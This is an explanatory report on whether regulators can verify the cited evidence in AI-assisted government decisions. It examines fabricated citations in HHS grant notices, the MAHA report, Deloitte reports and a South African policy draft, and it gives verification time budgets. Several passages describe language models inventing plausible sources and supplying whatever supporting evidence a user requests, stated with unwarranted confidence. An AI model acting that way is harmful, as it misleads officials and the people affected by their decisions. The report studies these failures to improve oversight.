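# Auditing AI-assisted government decisions: can regulators verify hundreds of cited data points?

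## What is there to check in an AI-supplied justification?

When a government body makes a rule, refuses a licence or ends a grant, it normally has to give reasons based on facts such as accident counts, cost estimates and the findings of published studies. Officials used to get those facts from junior staff, contractors and their own reading. Many now also get them from large language models, the AI systems behind tools such as ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot. A model can write a justification with hundreds of cited facts faster than anyone can read it.

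The signing official remains legally responsible for the decision. New Zealand's guidance for regulators, the Ministry for Regulation's *Responsible AI in Action* (2026), leaves accountability with the authorised decision-makers, "not with the tool and not with the vendor". An official therefore has to check the facts. This reviewer may or may not be the one who signs. How hard the facts are to check depends on how the drafters built the document. An auditable justification lets an independent reviewer test each claim, and its bearing on the decision, with a known and manageable amount of work. A long justification with many footnotes may not make this possible.

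### The decision file and where AI enters it

Rulemaking by United States federal agencies is a useful example because it is extensively documented. An agency publishes a proposed rule, takes public comments and then issues a final rule. Both the proposed and final rules carry a preamble explaining the law, the evidence and the reasoning. *Adoption of Recommendations* (2026), by the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that studies agency procedure, describes preambles whose contents range from contact details to cost-benefit analysis, comparison with alternatives and replies to significant comments. The statute requires only a "concise general statement" of a final rule's basis and purpose, but in practice preambles go far beyond that. In *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, Caputo (2026) gives the example of the national air-quality standard for fine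 particles, where changing one number took three years, 700,000 comments and a 200-page preamble.

The evidence behind the preamble is in the agency's records. A 2013 ACUS recommendation distinguished the rulemaking record (notices, comments, transcripts, advisory committee reports and whatever else the agency considered) from the public docket, the version outsiders can see. If someone sues, the agency sends the court an administrative record, which contains the documents it had before it when it decided, an index and an official's sworn certificate. Under the ACUS definition, a document counts as "considered" only if a person with substantive responsibility for the rule reviewed it and paid at least some attention to its contents. A study that only a model has processed therefore does not count as considered.

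AI is now used at nearly every stage. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) is a well-documented case. According to The National Law Review's *An Assessment of EPA's Progress in Deploying Artificial Intelligence in Regulatory Decision-Making* (2026), the agency already uses machine learning to rank scientific literature for reviews of air-quality standards, and plans a tool to extract data from pesticide registration documents. One of its regional offices is piloting generative AI that summarises public comments and drafts replies. That pilot is hard to reconcile with EPA's notice to commenters, last updated in October 2025, which allows AI to sort and summarise comments but says that humans draft the responses. Bloomberg Tax's *Trump's EPA Develops New AI Tool to Aid Staff, Not Decide Policy* reports that EPA staff also use a chatbot to summarise states' water-pollution reports of up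 to 80 pages, with mandatory human review.

Other agencies use AI in similar ways. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention analyses comments with generative AI, according to SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies*. Notice & Comment, a blog of the Yale Journal on Regulation, relays reporting that Transportation Department officials plan to have Google's Gemini draft proposed rules.

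Agencies delegated this work before AI. In Government Executive's *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions*, the regulation scholar Cary Coglianese recalls contractors photocopying comments, cutting them up and sorting the clippings. Checking depends on whether anyone still reads the source afterwards. Erickson (2026), in a presentation on AI in science and management, quotes an interviewee who uses AI as an index to comment letters: "this is where to go find it". That person then opens the letter, so the check happens in the course of the work. An official who pastes a summary straight into a preamble skips that check.

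### How much AI governments use

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal agencies for the president, publishes an inventory of their AI uses. The edition updated in April 2026 lists 3,611 uses, 445 of which agencies classed as high-impact. According to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*, the total includes planned uses, pilots and retired systems (about 9%), but excludes the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies. Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) puts the number deployed or in pilot at 1,818.

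Growth is harder to determine. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) gives a rise of 105% across 56 agencies, while Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) gives 69% across 41. Most of the gap comes from different totals for 2024, which were 1,757 uses in the first count and roughly 2,130 in the second. Some of the growth also comes from better reporting. NASA went from 18 entries to 425 but told FedScoop that its actual use had not changed much.

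None of these figures is a count of justifications. A use is high-impact only if the AI output is the "principal basis" for a decision or action, and EPA left its comment-reply pilot out of the category because it did not meet that test. A tool could supply every fact in a preamble and still not be classed as high-impact, as long as a person makes the decision. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the previous administration's policy, told FedScoop that it would be much easier to ask whether the AI is part of the decision-making process at all. The entries don't help much either. *AI Use by the US Government Is Ballooning* (Sanders and Schneier, 2026) found that most descriptions are one sentence long, and Brookings found that more than 85% of deployed high-impact uses lacked some of the required information on how agencies manage the risks.

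A remark by Eric Ueland, an OMB official quoted by FedScoop, may be a better guide to everyday drafting. He said that more than three quarters of the large agencies covered by the Chief Financial Officers Act had given at least one major chatbot to 10,000 or more employees.

Other governments disclose in different ways. Canada opened a public register of AI uses in 2025, and already required a risk assessment for automated systems that make administrative decisions about citizens. Since 2016, France has required agencies to tell people when an algorithm automated a decision about them, and to offer an appeal to a human. Sanders and Schneier call the French law arguably the international gold standard.

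### Five questions about one data point

A data point is one factual claim in a justification, together with the source cited for it. A true figure with the wrong source is still a bad data point, because nobody can confirm it from the file.

In the following example, the agency, its source and all the numbers are invented. The agency wants operators of old gas pipelines to inspect them every five years instead of every ten, and its justification contains 300 data points. One states that pipelines laid before 1970 have 1.8 serious leaks a year per 1,000 miles, and cites table 6 of a safety board's 2016 report. A reviewer can ask five questions about that sentence, and each tends to take more work to answer than the one before.

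**Does the source exist?** An existence check confirms that the cited source exists and is the one described. A reviewer with no knowledge of pipelines can do this by finding the source in the safety board's catalogue and comparing its title, author and year with those in the citation.

A support check means reading the source to see whether it contains what the claim attributes to it. This is faster with a locator, the exact place in the source (page, paragraph, table cell) where the support is. A locator such as "table 6" lets the reviewer open one page instead of searching the whole report. Table 6 gives a rate of 1.8 for leaks of all sizes, but the rate for serious leaks is 1.4, so the table would not support a claim that the rate for serious leaks is 1.8.

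**Is it reliable and current?** The board relied on operators' own reports, and its data stop in 2014. A later edition gives 1.1, because operators have since replaced some of the worst pipe. To catch these problems, the reviewer has to know that a later edition exists, or think to look for one, and has to understand how operators report leaks.

**Does the claim matter to the decision?** To answer this, the reviewer needs the agency's calculations. Suppose there are 20,000 miles of old pipe, the new inspection interval would prevent half the serious leaks, each leak does $3 million of damage, and the extra inspections cost $40 million a year. At 1.8 leaks per 1,000 miles there are 36 leaks a year, so the rule prevents 18 and the benefit is $54 million. At 1.4 the benefit falls to $42 million, which still slightly exceeds the cost. At 1.1 it is $33 million, and the rule loses money. The break-even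 rate is about 1.33. If the agency adopts only rules whose benefits exceed their costs, the leak rate is a decisive claim, meaning a data point whose falsity would change the decision. Misreading table 6 would not have changed the decision by itself, but using the outdated edition does. A wrong date for the region's first pipeline elsewhere in the preamble would be embarrassing but would not affect the decision.

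**What was left out?** Suppose a state regulator had already tried five-year inspections and found that they prevented a quarter of serious leaks, not half. Even at the original 1.8, the benefit would then be $27 million. If the justification never mentions the trial, checking its citations can't reveal the omission, because all 300 data points could be correct. To find it, the reviewer has to do a new literature search, with no obvious place to stop.

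The rising effort matters because *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (Ascher, 2026) proposes that agencies should not use a model's output where verifying it would take about as much effort as doing the analysis themselves. A lawyer can check whether a rule fits the holding of one case, but checking a model's conclusion that the rule fits all relevant precedent is far harder. By that standard, existence and support checks will often be practical for a single data point, while a proper search for omissions may mean redoing the research.

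Skerry (2026) goes further in *Don't Believe the Hype*, a memo for the campaign group Public Citizen, and argues that verifying an AI-built record and looking for what it lacks would probably take longer than having experts build the record. Public Citizen opposes AI in rulemaking altogether, and the memo offers no measurements. Even if its time estimate is wrong, reviewers would still need to check for omissions.

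### Who might do the checking

The drafting staff see the most, because they have the sources, their prompts and the model's output. But they are also under the deadline pressure that the model was supposed to relieve, and they may have asked it to support a conclusion their superiors had already reached. Ascher wants agencies to limit their use of models to what staff have time to review, and to show reviewers the prompts. Time alone may not be enough. The Ministry for Regulation warns that automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny, can grow as reviewers get used to a system.

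The signing official usually sees the file late, when it looks finished. They can demand any document in the building but have many other files to sign, so they depend on what staff report about their own checks.

Inspectors general and public auditors work outside the team that drafted the decision. They can spend months on a file and have a strong incentive to find fault, but they often start after the decision has taken effect. Auditors also check their own reports through a process they call referencing, in which someone outside the team that drafted the report checks every sentence against its evidence.

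A court has authority over the agency, but it works from the administrative record, often only from the parts that the parties cite. It asks whether the evidence rationally supports the decision. ACUS recommends that courts presume the agency compiled that record properly, unless a challenger makes a strong showing otherwise. A court is therefore likely to miss a bad citation that no party has noticed.

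The remaining potential checkers are the people the decision affects. A pipeline company has a financial stake in the decision and employs engineers who know the real leak rate. It will scrutinise the data points that hurt it and ignore errors in its favour. It must work from the public docket within the comment period, and agencies may withhold privileged material from both the docket and the court. A family living beside the pipeline has the same right to comment but doesn't have engineers to check the data.

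### How a language model produces a citation

A language model generates text piece by piece, each piece a statistically likely continuation of the words before it. Without a search tool, it generates references the same way and doesn't look anything up. Its training data contain a huge number of references, so it easily reproduces their form, with plausible surnames, a year, a title with the right vocabulary, and a publisher that does issue such reports. The likely continuation is usually correct for a famous, often-cited source, but for an obscure pipeline report it may be an invented title. An invented study is the standard example of a hallucination, false content that an AI model presents as fact. A legal complaint that Skerry quotes refers to news reports of federal health agencies relying on false AI-generated material.

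When the model has a search tool, the system sends a query to a search engine or document store and copies the retrieved passages into the model's input. The model then writes an answer with pointers to those passages. The source now usually exists, so an existence check will pass, but the remaining errors take more work to find. The search may have returned the older edition, or the model may have taken a figure from the neighbouring column, or written a sentence from its training data and attached the nearest link. Whatever the search did not return is also missing from the answer, and the reader cannot see the gap. The wording of the request makes this worse. Models tend to give users what they ask for, so a request for evidence in favour of five-year inspections will mostly return supporting evidence.

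A reader cannot tell from the prose which of these things happened. According to Ascher, how true a text sounds is only loosely correlated with its accuracy, and models tend to sound confident either way. A human drafter who cannot find the table may leave a blank or a query in the margin, while a model often writes the unsupported sentence in the same tone as the supported one.

Asking the model to explain its output is not enough. The Regulatory Review's *AI as "Arbitrary" Intelligence* points out that the reason a model gives for an output need not be the reason that produced it. Ascher suggests asking the same question several times, because each answer depends partly on chance and disagreement between answers is a warning. Agreement is weaker evidence, because if every run retrieves the 2016 report, every run can return 1.8.

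## What kinds of error turn up in the evidence that governments cite?

The easiest errors to prove are citations to studies that nobody can find. *Hennepin County v. HHS*, a lawsuit over federal grants, is the best-documented case, because a lawyer described under oath how her team looked for every article the government cited.

### Seven articles in two grant notices

The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) runs the Teen Pregnancy Prevention Program, which funds sex education by local governments and charities. Congress gave it $101 million for 2026. About three quarters of the money is for Tier 1 grants, which must repeat programmes "proven effective through rigorous evaluation". The rest is for Tier 2 grants, which develop and test new ones.

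On 23 June 2026 HHS published a funding notice for each tier, with new conditions. One required grantees to promote "body literacy", meaning an understanding of how a healthy body works. Three days later HHS cancelled nearly all the existing grants, more than 50 programmes according to Education Week (2026). Two counties, a Planned Parenthood affiliate and the sex-education group SIECUS sued on 14 July.

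HHS told applicants that girls who learn body literacy "are much more likely to remain abstinent compared to their body-illiterate peers". The plaintiffs argued in their main brief, Hennepin County's *Mem in Support of 705 stay* (2026), that several of the articles cited for this claim appear not to exist. Their evidence is a declaration by Kate Talmor, one of their lawyers, filed with Hennepin County's *Plaintiffs’ Motion for 5 U.S.C. § 705 Stay and Preliminary Injunction* (2026).

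On 4 July, 11 days after the notices came out, a legal assistant searched for all seven articles cited in them. She had experience checking citations for legal briefs and regulatory comments. She pasted each author, title and publication into Google and got exact matches for two. For the other five, she checked the publisher's index, then the authors' websites, CVs and publication lists on PubMed and Google Scholar.

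Two of the five appear to be invented. HHS cited "Understanding Factors Contributing to Unintended Pregnancy" by Kelli S. Hall and others, on pages 1–8 of the March 2012 issue of the *American Journal of Public Health*. Hall is a real professor and the journal is real, but the issue contains nothing by her and her CV lists no such article. The page numbers are also wrong, since the journal seems to number its pages continuously across issues and the print articles in that issue start at page 388.

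The other is a 2004 publication on abstinence and teen fertility awareness, which HHS attributed to "H. M. Klaus" and the Life Issues Institute, an anti-abortion group. The assistant checked the institute's online library for 2004, searched its website for the name and scanned the publications of Hanna Klaus, an obstetrician with public anti-abortion views. She found nothing similar. This is a little weaker than the evidence on Hall, because a small organisation's old pamphlet may exist only on paper, whereas a journal's index should be complete.

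The remaining three citations resemble real articles that appeared elsewhere:

- HHS cited "Missed Conception: Fertility Knowledge and Pregnancy Risk" by Chelsea Polis and Laurie Zabin, in the journal *Contraception*. Polis and Zabin did write "Missed Conceptions or Misconceptions", in *Perspectives on Sexual and Reproductive Health*. It is about unmarried young adults who believe they are infertile.
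- HHS cited an article by Lisa Manhart and three co-authors on "sex partner concurrency", or overlapping sexual relationships, among adolescents. Manhart's real article appeared in a different journal and studied city residents aged 18 to 39.
- HHS cited a review by Irit Sinai and others in the *Journal of Midwifery & Women's Health*, which did not publish it. The real article reviews fertility-awareness methods of family planning, according to Crosscheck's *The Footnotes Were the New Part* (2026), an analysis on an accountability-journalism site. HHS had used it to support the claim about abstinence.

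The Manhart citation is the most misleading of the three. Someone, or some system, replaced "Urban 18-39-Year-Olds" in the title with "Adolescents", so a study of adults looked like evidence about teenagers. A reviewer who read only the footnote would have thought the source highly relevant.

The two articles the assistant found straight away were an editorial defining health promotion and a study of a pelvic health curriculum in schools. The plaintiffs did not challenge either article. Judging by its title, the study measured what girls knew after the curriculum, not whether they abstained from sex.

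Most of the errors were in the more important notice, the one for Tier 1, where the law requires proof. It cited six of the seven articles, including all five bad ones. The Tier 2 notice cited four, two of them bad. Checking any three of the seven articles would have turned up at least one bad citation.

### What the court decided

In a ruling on 19 August 2026, Judge Christopher Cooper wrote that the notices cited public health studies that appeared not to exist or not to support the claims they were cited for. He called this "a hallmark of AI-generated citations". He inferred AI use from the pattern of errors and did not cite an admission by HHS, a prompt or a chatbot log.

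The inference is reasonable, because a model without a search tool tends to combine a real scholar, a real journal and a plausible title that do not belong together. Four of the five bad citations also use the same style for volume and issue numbers, while the two good ones each use a different style, so the bad ones may well have come from one source. A careless person copying from an unreliable bibliography could also have produced the three near misses, though the Hall citation is harder to explain that way.

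HHS seems not to have contested the errors. Hennepin County's *Plaintiffs’ Reply in Support of Motion for 5 U.S.C. § 705 Stay* (2026) notes that the government did not defend the sources. HHS argued instead that an emergency motion left no room to discuss the merits fully, and that a later review would show it had acted reasonably.

The false citations were only part of the case against the policy. Cooper accepted that HHS may form its own views on teen pregnancy, but said it may not impose conditions on grantees that are unreasonable, unexplained or contrary to Congress's intent. Public Citizen, whose lawyers represent some of the plaintiffs, quotes his objection that HHS wanted to teach teenagers to avoid pregnancy without discussing the realities of unprotected sex. He concluded that the policy was likely "arbitrary and capricious", the legal test for unreasoned agency action.

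Cooper also pointed out that HHS required body literacy in Tier 1, which is reserved for programmes already proven to work, although HHS itself had noted a "near absence of body literacy education standards nationwide". Even five genuine articles linking body literacy to abstinence would not have amounted to a tested programme that grantees could repeat.

Crosscheck goes further and argues that the fabrications appeared exactly where the law required evidence and HHS had none. That fits models' tendency to supply whatever support a user asks for. But nobody has shown who wrote the footnotes or what they asked a model for, so this explanation is a guess.

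*Order on Plaintiffs’ Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (Cooper, 2026) granted the plaintiffs' request in part and denied it in part. It bars HHS from implementing the 2026 policy until a final ruling, to the extent that the opinion allows. News reports differed on what this meant for the cancelled grants. *Community Health Grants Spared For Now* (Vohnoutka, 2026) gave the impression that the money was safe. *Judge Lets Trump Admin Defund Planned Parenthood’s Sex Ed Programs for Now* (Ertelt, 2026), written for an anti-abortion outlet, reported that HHS could not apply the new criteria to future grants but that Planned Parenthood's programmes stayed defunded. The partial denial fits Ertelt's account better.

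The dispute then turned to who would get the money. The plaintiffs filed a motion on 2 September asking the court to have the funds held, and HHS responded nine days later, according to Georgetown Law's list of filings. In October, the county's attorneys alleged that HHS had illegally awarded funds to a contractor linked to President Trump, out of public view and with unusual haste (Fitzgerald, 2026, *Minn. county alleges federal administration illegally awarded teen pregnancy prevention funds*). The case was still unresolved when Fitzgerald's article appeared on 22 October.

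### Four other cases

HHS had a similar problem a year earlier. In May 2025 the Make America Healthy Again Commission, led by Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr., published a report on chronic disease in children. Reporters at the news outlet NOTUS spent five days checking its 522 citations, according to Gizmodo's *RFK Jr.’s ‘Make America Healthy Again’ Report Cites Fake Studies*. They found seven cited studies that appeared not to exist and dozens of smaller faults, which Science's *Officials downplay fake citations in high-profile report on children’s health* lists as broken links, missing or incorrect authors and wrong issue numbers.

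Some of the real studies did not support the report either. The commission cited one review as evidence that psychotherapy works better than medication for children. Joanne McKenzie, who co-wrote the review, told NOTUS that it compared antidepressants with each other and with a placebo, and did not cover psychotherapy.

The White House blamed "formatting issues" and, under close public attention, issued a corrected version. Bioethics Today's *Citation Accuracy in the Make America Healthy Again Report (MAHA)* notes that the revision removed all but one of the nonexistent studies.

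The consultancy Deloitte produced two of the other documents. Australia's employment department paid it about A$440,000 to review the system that penalises welfare recipients for missing their obligations, and published the 237-page report in July 2025. Christopher Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, noticed that Deloitte had credited a law professor at his university with a book Rudge had never heard of. The Associated Press reported that October that he had found up to 20 errors. The report also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte corrected the report, disclosed that it had used an OpenAI model and refunded part of the fee.

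In Canada, the government of Newfoundland and Labrador paid Deloitte nearly C$1.6 million for a health workforce plan. The Independent, a local news site, found false citations in the plan six months after its release. A nursing professor listed as an author of one cited paper told the site that the paper did not exist. Deloitte said it had not used AI to write the plan, only to support a small number of citations.

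South Africa's communications minister, Solly Malatsi, withdrew a draft national AI policy in April 2026 after the news site News24 reported that it cited non-existent academic articles. He said the most plausible explanation was that the drafters had included AI-generated citations without verifying them.

| Document | Bad citations reported | Who caught them | Time after publication |
|---|---|---|---|
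| HHS grant notices | 5 of 7 articles: 2 apparently invented, 3 in the wrong journal | The plaintiffs' legal team | 11 days |
| US children's health report | 7 of 522 apparently invented, plus dozens of smaller faults | Reporters | 1 week |
| Deloitte report for Australia | Up to 20 errors; the reference list later shrank from 141 entries to 127 | An academic | Less than 2 months |
| Deloitte plan for Newfoundland and Labrador | At least 4 | Reporters | 6 months |
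| South Africa's draft AI policy | At least 6 of 67 academic citations | Reporters | About 2 weeks |

These counts can't be compared as error rates, because most are minimums and the people checking did not all look for the same things. The plaintiffs' lawyers tried to find every article in the notices, while a reporter can publish a story after confirming a few fakes.

In all five cases, people outside the bodies that wrote and published the documents exposed the errors. The documents were public, and most covered subjects on which somebody was ready to look for faults. Many decisions have no such audience. A letter refusing a single licence may interest only one person outside the agency, who may not know how to search a journal index.

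The evidence of AI use also varies. Deloitte admitted using AI in both cases. The Washington Post found that some web addresses in the notes of the children's health report contained a marker that OpenAI's software attaches to citations. Malatsi said AI was the likely explanation. In the HHS case, the court relied on the pattern alone. A reviewer doesn't need to settle whether AI was used, because a citation to a non-existent article is useless either way.

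Both Deloitte and the White House maintained that the errors did not affect the substance of their reports. That may be true. But if a report drops faulty sources and keeps the recommendation they supported, either other evidence supports the recommendation or it was never based on those sources. Readers cannot tell which without a document that links each recommendation to its evidence.

### Six types of error and the checks that catch them

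The table takes its examples from the five cases where possible. None of the best-known errors in those cases was an outdated figure, so that example comes from the invented pipeline justification.

| Type of error | Example | What catches it |
|---|---|---|
| Invented source | The Hall article in the HHS notices | An existence check |
| Wrong attribution | The Polis and Zabin article, with the wrong title and journal | An existence check that compares every part of the citation |
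| Real source that does not support the claim | The antidepressant review cited as evidence on psychotherapy | A support check |
| Outdated figure | A leak rate from a 2016 report after a newer edition has appeared | A search for later editions, by someone who knows the subject |
| Omission | HHS's own review of proven programmes, missing from the Tier 1 notice | A new search for evidence |
| Bad inference | Requiring an approach with almost no existing standards in a tier for proven programmes | Working through the reasoning from the evidence to the decision |

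An existence check can miss a wrong attribution if the reviewer accepts a loose match. Searching for "Manhart sex partner concurrency" brings up a real article by a real expert, and a hurried reviewer might mark the citation as verified. The legal assistant compared the title, journal, volume and issue, so she noticed that the article she had found was not the one HHS cited.

Correcting a wrong attribution can also hide a more serious error. An editor could replace the false title and journal with the true ones. The footnote would then pass every check that the source exists, but it would still cite a study of adults for a claim about teenagers. Talmor's declaration therefore relied on her own reading of the studies as well as the assistant's searches.

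The omission in the HHS notices concerns the Teen Pregnancy Prevention Evidence Review, the department's own process for identifying programmes that work. In 2023 HHS pointed applicants to the review's criteria, but according to the plaintiffs' brief, the 2026 notice for Tier 1 neither mentions the review nor explains why HHS abandoned it. The plaintiffs noticed because they had chosen their programmes from the review's list. Someone without that history could have checked all seven articles without learning that the review existed.

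A reviewer who works from a list of footnotes will also miss claims that have no citation. The Tier 1 notice calls for boys to learn how "repeated or artificially stimulated arousal may affect neural development", and the plaintiffs point out in their brief that HHS gave no source for this.

Invented sources make up most of the known cases, but they may not be the most common type of error, because they are also the easiest to prove. A reporter with no medical training can establish in an afternoon that an article does not exist, and the finding is easy to summarize in a headline. Showing that an agency used an old leak rate or left out an inconvenient trial takes expertise and leaves room for argument, so these errors are much less likely to be caught.

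### How often people and models get it wrong

The known cases are not a random sample, so they cannot show how many errors to expect in an ordinary file. A better starting point is research on journal articles written by people. *Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Quotation Inaccuracy in Medicine* (Baethge and Jergas, 2025) combined 46 studies covering about 32,000 quotations. A "quotation" here is any statement attributed to a source, not only a passage in quotation marks. Researchers in those studies looked up the sources cited in medical articles and judged whether each source supported the claim.

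About 17% of the quotations were wrong, and about 8% were seriously wrong, meaning the source did not support the statement at all. A 2015 review by the same two researchers had found rates of about 25% and 12%. The newer analysis found no significant improvement in accuracy over the years.

If the same rates applied to a justification with 300 data points, about 51 would be wrong, 24 of them seriously, even if no one had used AI. The rates for government documents could be higher or lower. Medical authors know their field and face peer review, but they have little reason to expect anyone to look up their references. Agency staff may have less expertise, but they may also have more hostile readers, who would be more likely to check.

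People writing about false citations make such mistakes too. Crosscheck's article on the HHS notices attributes a sentence about the two grant tiers to the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. The plaintiffs' brief attributes the same sentence to a 2020 decision of the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states. At least one attribution is presumably wrong. The error would not affect either argument, and only someone comparing the two documents would notice it.

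Compared with human error rates, some of the AI cases look less unusual than others. A report in which one source in twelve fails to support its claim would be typical of the medical literature, but one with five bad citations out of seven would not. The comparison is imperfect because the meta-analysis measured whether sources support claims, while most of the scandals were about whether the sources existed. The seven invented studies in the children's health report are only about 1% of its citations, but that figure does not show how many of the remaining 515 support what the commission wrote. Bioethics Today also raises the question of whether the reported errors were anomalies or part of a wider pattern.

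For AI models, the most widely available figures instead measure how often a model guesses when it does not know the answer. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, calls this the "hallucination rate" and measures it by asking models difficult factual questions. In *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026), the firm reported that GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort guessed on 59% of the questions it could not answer correctly. The firm's October figures were 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

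The 59% figure is the share of wrong answers among the questions that the model did not answer correctly. It leaves out every question the model got right, so it is not the share of the model's statements that are false. Suppose model A answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly, answers 59 wrongly and declines the other 41. Its hallucination rate is 59%, but only 59 of its 959 answers are wrong, or about 6%. Model B answers 300 correctly, answers 77 wrongly and declines the other 623. Its hallucination rate is 11%, but 77 of its 377 answers are wrong, or about 20%. An official who chose model B for its lower hallucination rate would get a larger share of false answers.

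The rate is still useful for choosing a drafting tool. When it lacks evidence, a model that rarely guesses is more likely to leave a gap that staff can see and fill. But the test's questions are about facts, not sources, and an official's drafting tool may have access to a search engine or the agency's own files. To measure how often a model's citations are wrong, someone has to check a sample against the sources, as researchers did for the medical journals.

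## How long would it take to check hundreds of data points?

A regulator can estimate the total time by multiplying the number of items at each level of checking by the minutes each item takes, then adding the results. The budget below is for an invented file of 300 data points, and all its times are assumptions.

| Task | Items | Time per item | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence checks | 300 | 2 minutes | 10 hours |
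| Support checks | 300 | 10 minutes | 50 hours |
| Calculations redone | 30 | 1 hour | 30 hours |
| Whole file | | | 90 hours |

One person working on this full time, at 40 hours a week, would need a little over two weeks. If staff cost $100 an hour, the check would cost $9,000. An agency can afford that for a rule like the pipeline one, which would cost operators $40 million a year.

Checking every data point is less practical for small decisions. Suppose a benefits official decides 500 cases in a working year of 1,700 hours. That leaves 3.4 hours per case, including time to meet the applicant and write the decision. At the rates above, a file with only 30 data points and three calculations would take nine hours to check.

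The total also depends on how many different sources the file cites. In a sample timetable from Harvard Law Review's *HLR Example Competition Schedules 2026* (2026), students competing to join the journal check an article's footnotes "one source — not footnote — at a time". A source that supports five data points needs only one existence check, and the reviewer has to open it only once. If the 300 data points cite 100 sources, the existence checks take a little over three hours instead of ten.

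### Measured times

The best timings come from systematic reviews, studies that use a fixed procedure to collect all the research on a question. Reviewers extract the same facts from every paper, and a second person often verifies them. Gates, Gates and colleagues (2021), in *Creating efficiencies in the extraction of data from randomized trials*, had three experienced reviewers time themselves on 75 clinical trials. Verifying 21 facts that a colleague had already extracted took a median of 8 minutes per trial, or about 23 seconds per fact. The reviewers had the paper open and knew what to look for, and some of the facts were as simple as the first author's name. Extracting the facts took twice as long as verifying them.

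Other teams were slower. In a pilot for *A foundation model for human-AI collaboration in medical literature mining*, two medical researchers working without AI averaged 114 seconds per extraction task. Jensen, Danielsen and colleagues (2025), in *ChatGPT-4o can serve as the second rater for data extraction*, report that people took 25 to 30 hours to extract 242 data points from 11 papers on preventing falls, or six to seven minutes per data point. Two people extracted the data independently, so if the hours cover both of them, each spent half that time per data point.

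Fact-checking a news article falls in between. The 22 participants in *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)* (2026) had software tools and averaged six verdicts in 24 minutes, or about four minutes each. They were not professional fact-checkers, and they called the claim unverifiable in 11% of their verdicts. The reporters who checked the 522 citations in the US children's health report took five days. If they worked eight-hour days, that is 4.6 minutes of each reporter's time per citation.

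Lawyers routinely check citations, but their figures are harder to use. According to *Citation Frustrations — And Solutions* (2000), one American law journal required its junior staff to do 170 hours a semester of proofreading, source checking and office work, but this total doesn't show how long each citation took. UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist* reports that a court ordered a lawyer to pay more than $55,000 for the time opponents had spent dealing with AI fabrications. At an assumed $400 an hour, that is nearly 140 hours, but much of that time may have been spent writing motions.

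The task most like checking an AI-written justification took the longest. In *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026), PhD-level specialists checked claims in AI-written research reports. The project took more than 400 hours and produced a test set of 621 claims, or about 39 minutes per claim. The specialists went over the claims four times, so each pass averaged roughly ten minutes per claim. But the researchers found that a single difficult claim could take hours because the evidence was scattered across several technical papers.

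The next table replaces the assumed ten minutes per support check with these measured times. It keeps the 10 hours for existence checks and the 30 hours for calculations.

| Basis for the support check | Time per item | 300 support checks | Whole file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gates and colleagues (verification) | 23 seconds | 2 hours | 42 hours |
| *A foundation model for human-AI collaboration in medical literature mining* | 1.9 minutes | 9.5 hours | 49.5 hours |
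| *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)* | 4 minutes | 20 hours | 60 hours |
| Jensen and colleagues | 6–7 minutes | 31–37 hours | 71–77 hours |
| Assumption in the first table | 10 minutes | 50 hours | 90 hours |
| Huang and colleagues (all four rounds) | 39 minutes | 193 hours | 233 hours |

Checking would therefore take about one to six working weeks, depending mostly on the kind of claim. Ten minutes is probably more than enough to check a leak rate with a locator for table 6. A statement like "more frequent inspection reduces serious leaks" probably needs longer, because it may rest on several studies that disagree.

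When support checks are fast, the calculations take most of the time (30 of the 42 hours in the top row), so the total depends most on the assumption that each calculation takes one hour. A reviewer could redo the pipeline rule's benefit calculation in a few minutes because it has only four inputs, but redoing a model of how pollution spreads across a city might take days.

Agencies can reduce the total time by checking only a sample, as auditors do, or by using software. Reviewers in *FactReview* (2026) took 25 minutes per research paper with an AI tool and 96 minutes without one. However, *Efficacy of a Large Language Model Data Extraction System in Evidence Reviews*, a randomised trial of AI-assisted data extraction, found that the time saved was not statistically significant.

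### What a careful reviewer still misses

A reviewer who spends the hours may still miss errors. The specialists in the *DeepFact* study worked in their own fields and knew that their full pay depended on passing hidden tests. The researchers had mixed in test claims with known answers, and four out of five contained a planted error, such as a misattributed citation or a reversed cause and effect. Without AI help, the specialists judged only 60.8% of the test claims correctly, while someone who marked every claim wrong would have scored 80%. The specialists must have missed between 24% and 49% of the planted errors, depending on how well they did on the correct claims.

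At the error rate found in medical journals, about 24 of the 300 data points would be seriously wrong. A reviewer who missed errors as often as these specialists would leave 6 to 12 of them in the file. Many claims in a government file are simpler than those in the study, so the true number may be lower. But people make mistakes on simple work too. The two medical researchers who averaged 114 seconds per task got about one in five wrong.

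Huang and colleagues also found in a pilot that people concentrated well on the first several claims, then got worse as the session went on. Fifty hours of support checks will therefore take more than five ten-hour days. If a reviewer can check carefully for five hours a day, the 90-hour file takes 18 working days.

People in the pilot were also slower and less accurate when they checked a report slightly outside their own subject, even if it was only on another branch of language-model research. The pipeline justification would draw on metallurgy, economics and law, so a single reviewer would be outside their field for much of it.

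The 90 hours also leave out two of the five questions about a data point: whether the source is reliable and current, and what the justification omits. Looking for later editions of 100 sources, at five minutes each, might add eight hours. Systematic reviews give an idea of how long a thorough search for omissions can take. *Evaluating a Customized Version of ChatGPT for Systematic Review Data Extraction* cites an average of 67 weeks to complete and publish a review, with five authors and a cost of around $140,000. An agency wouldn't need such an elaborate search to find one state regulator's inspection trial, but someone would still have to look, and the budget includes no hours for that.

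### A draft in 20 minutes

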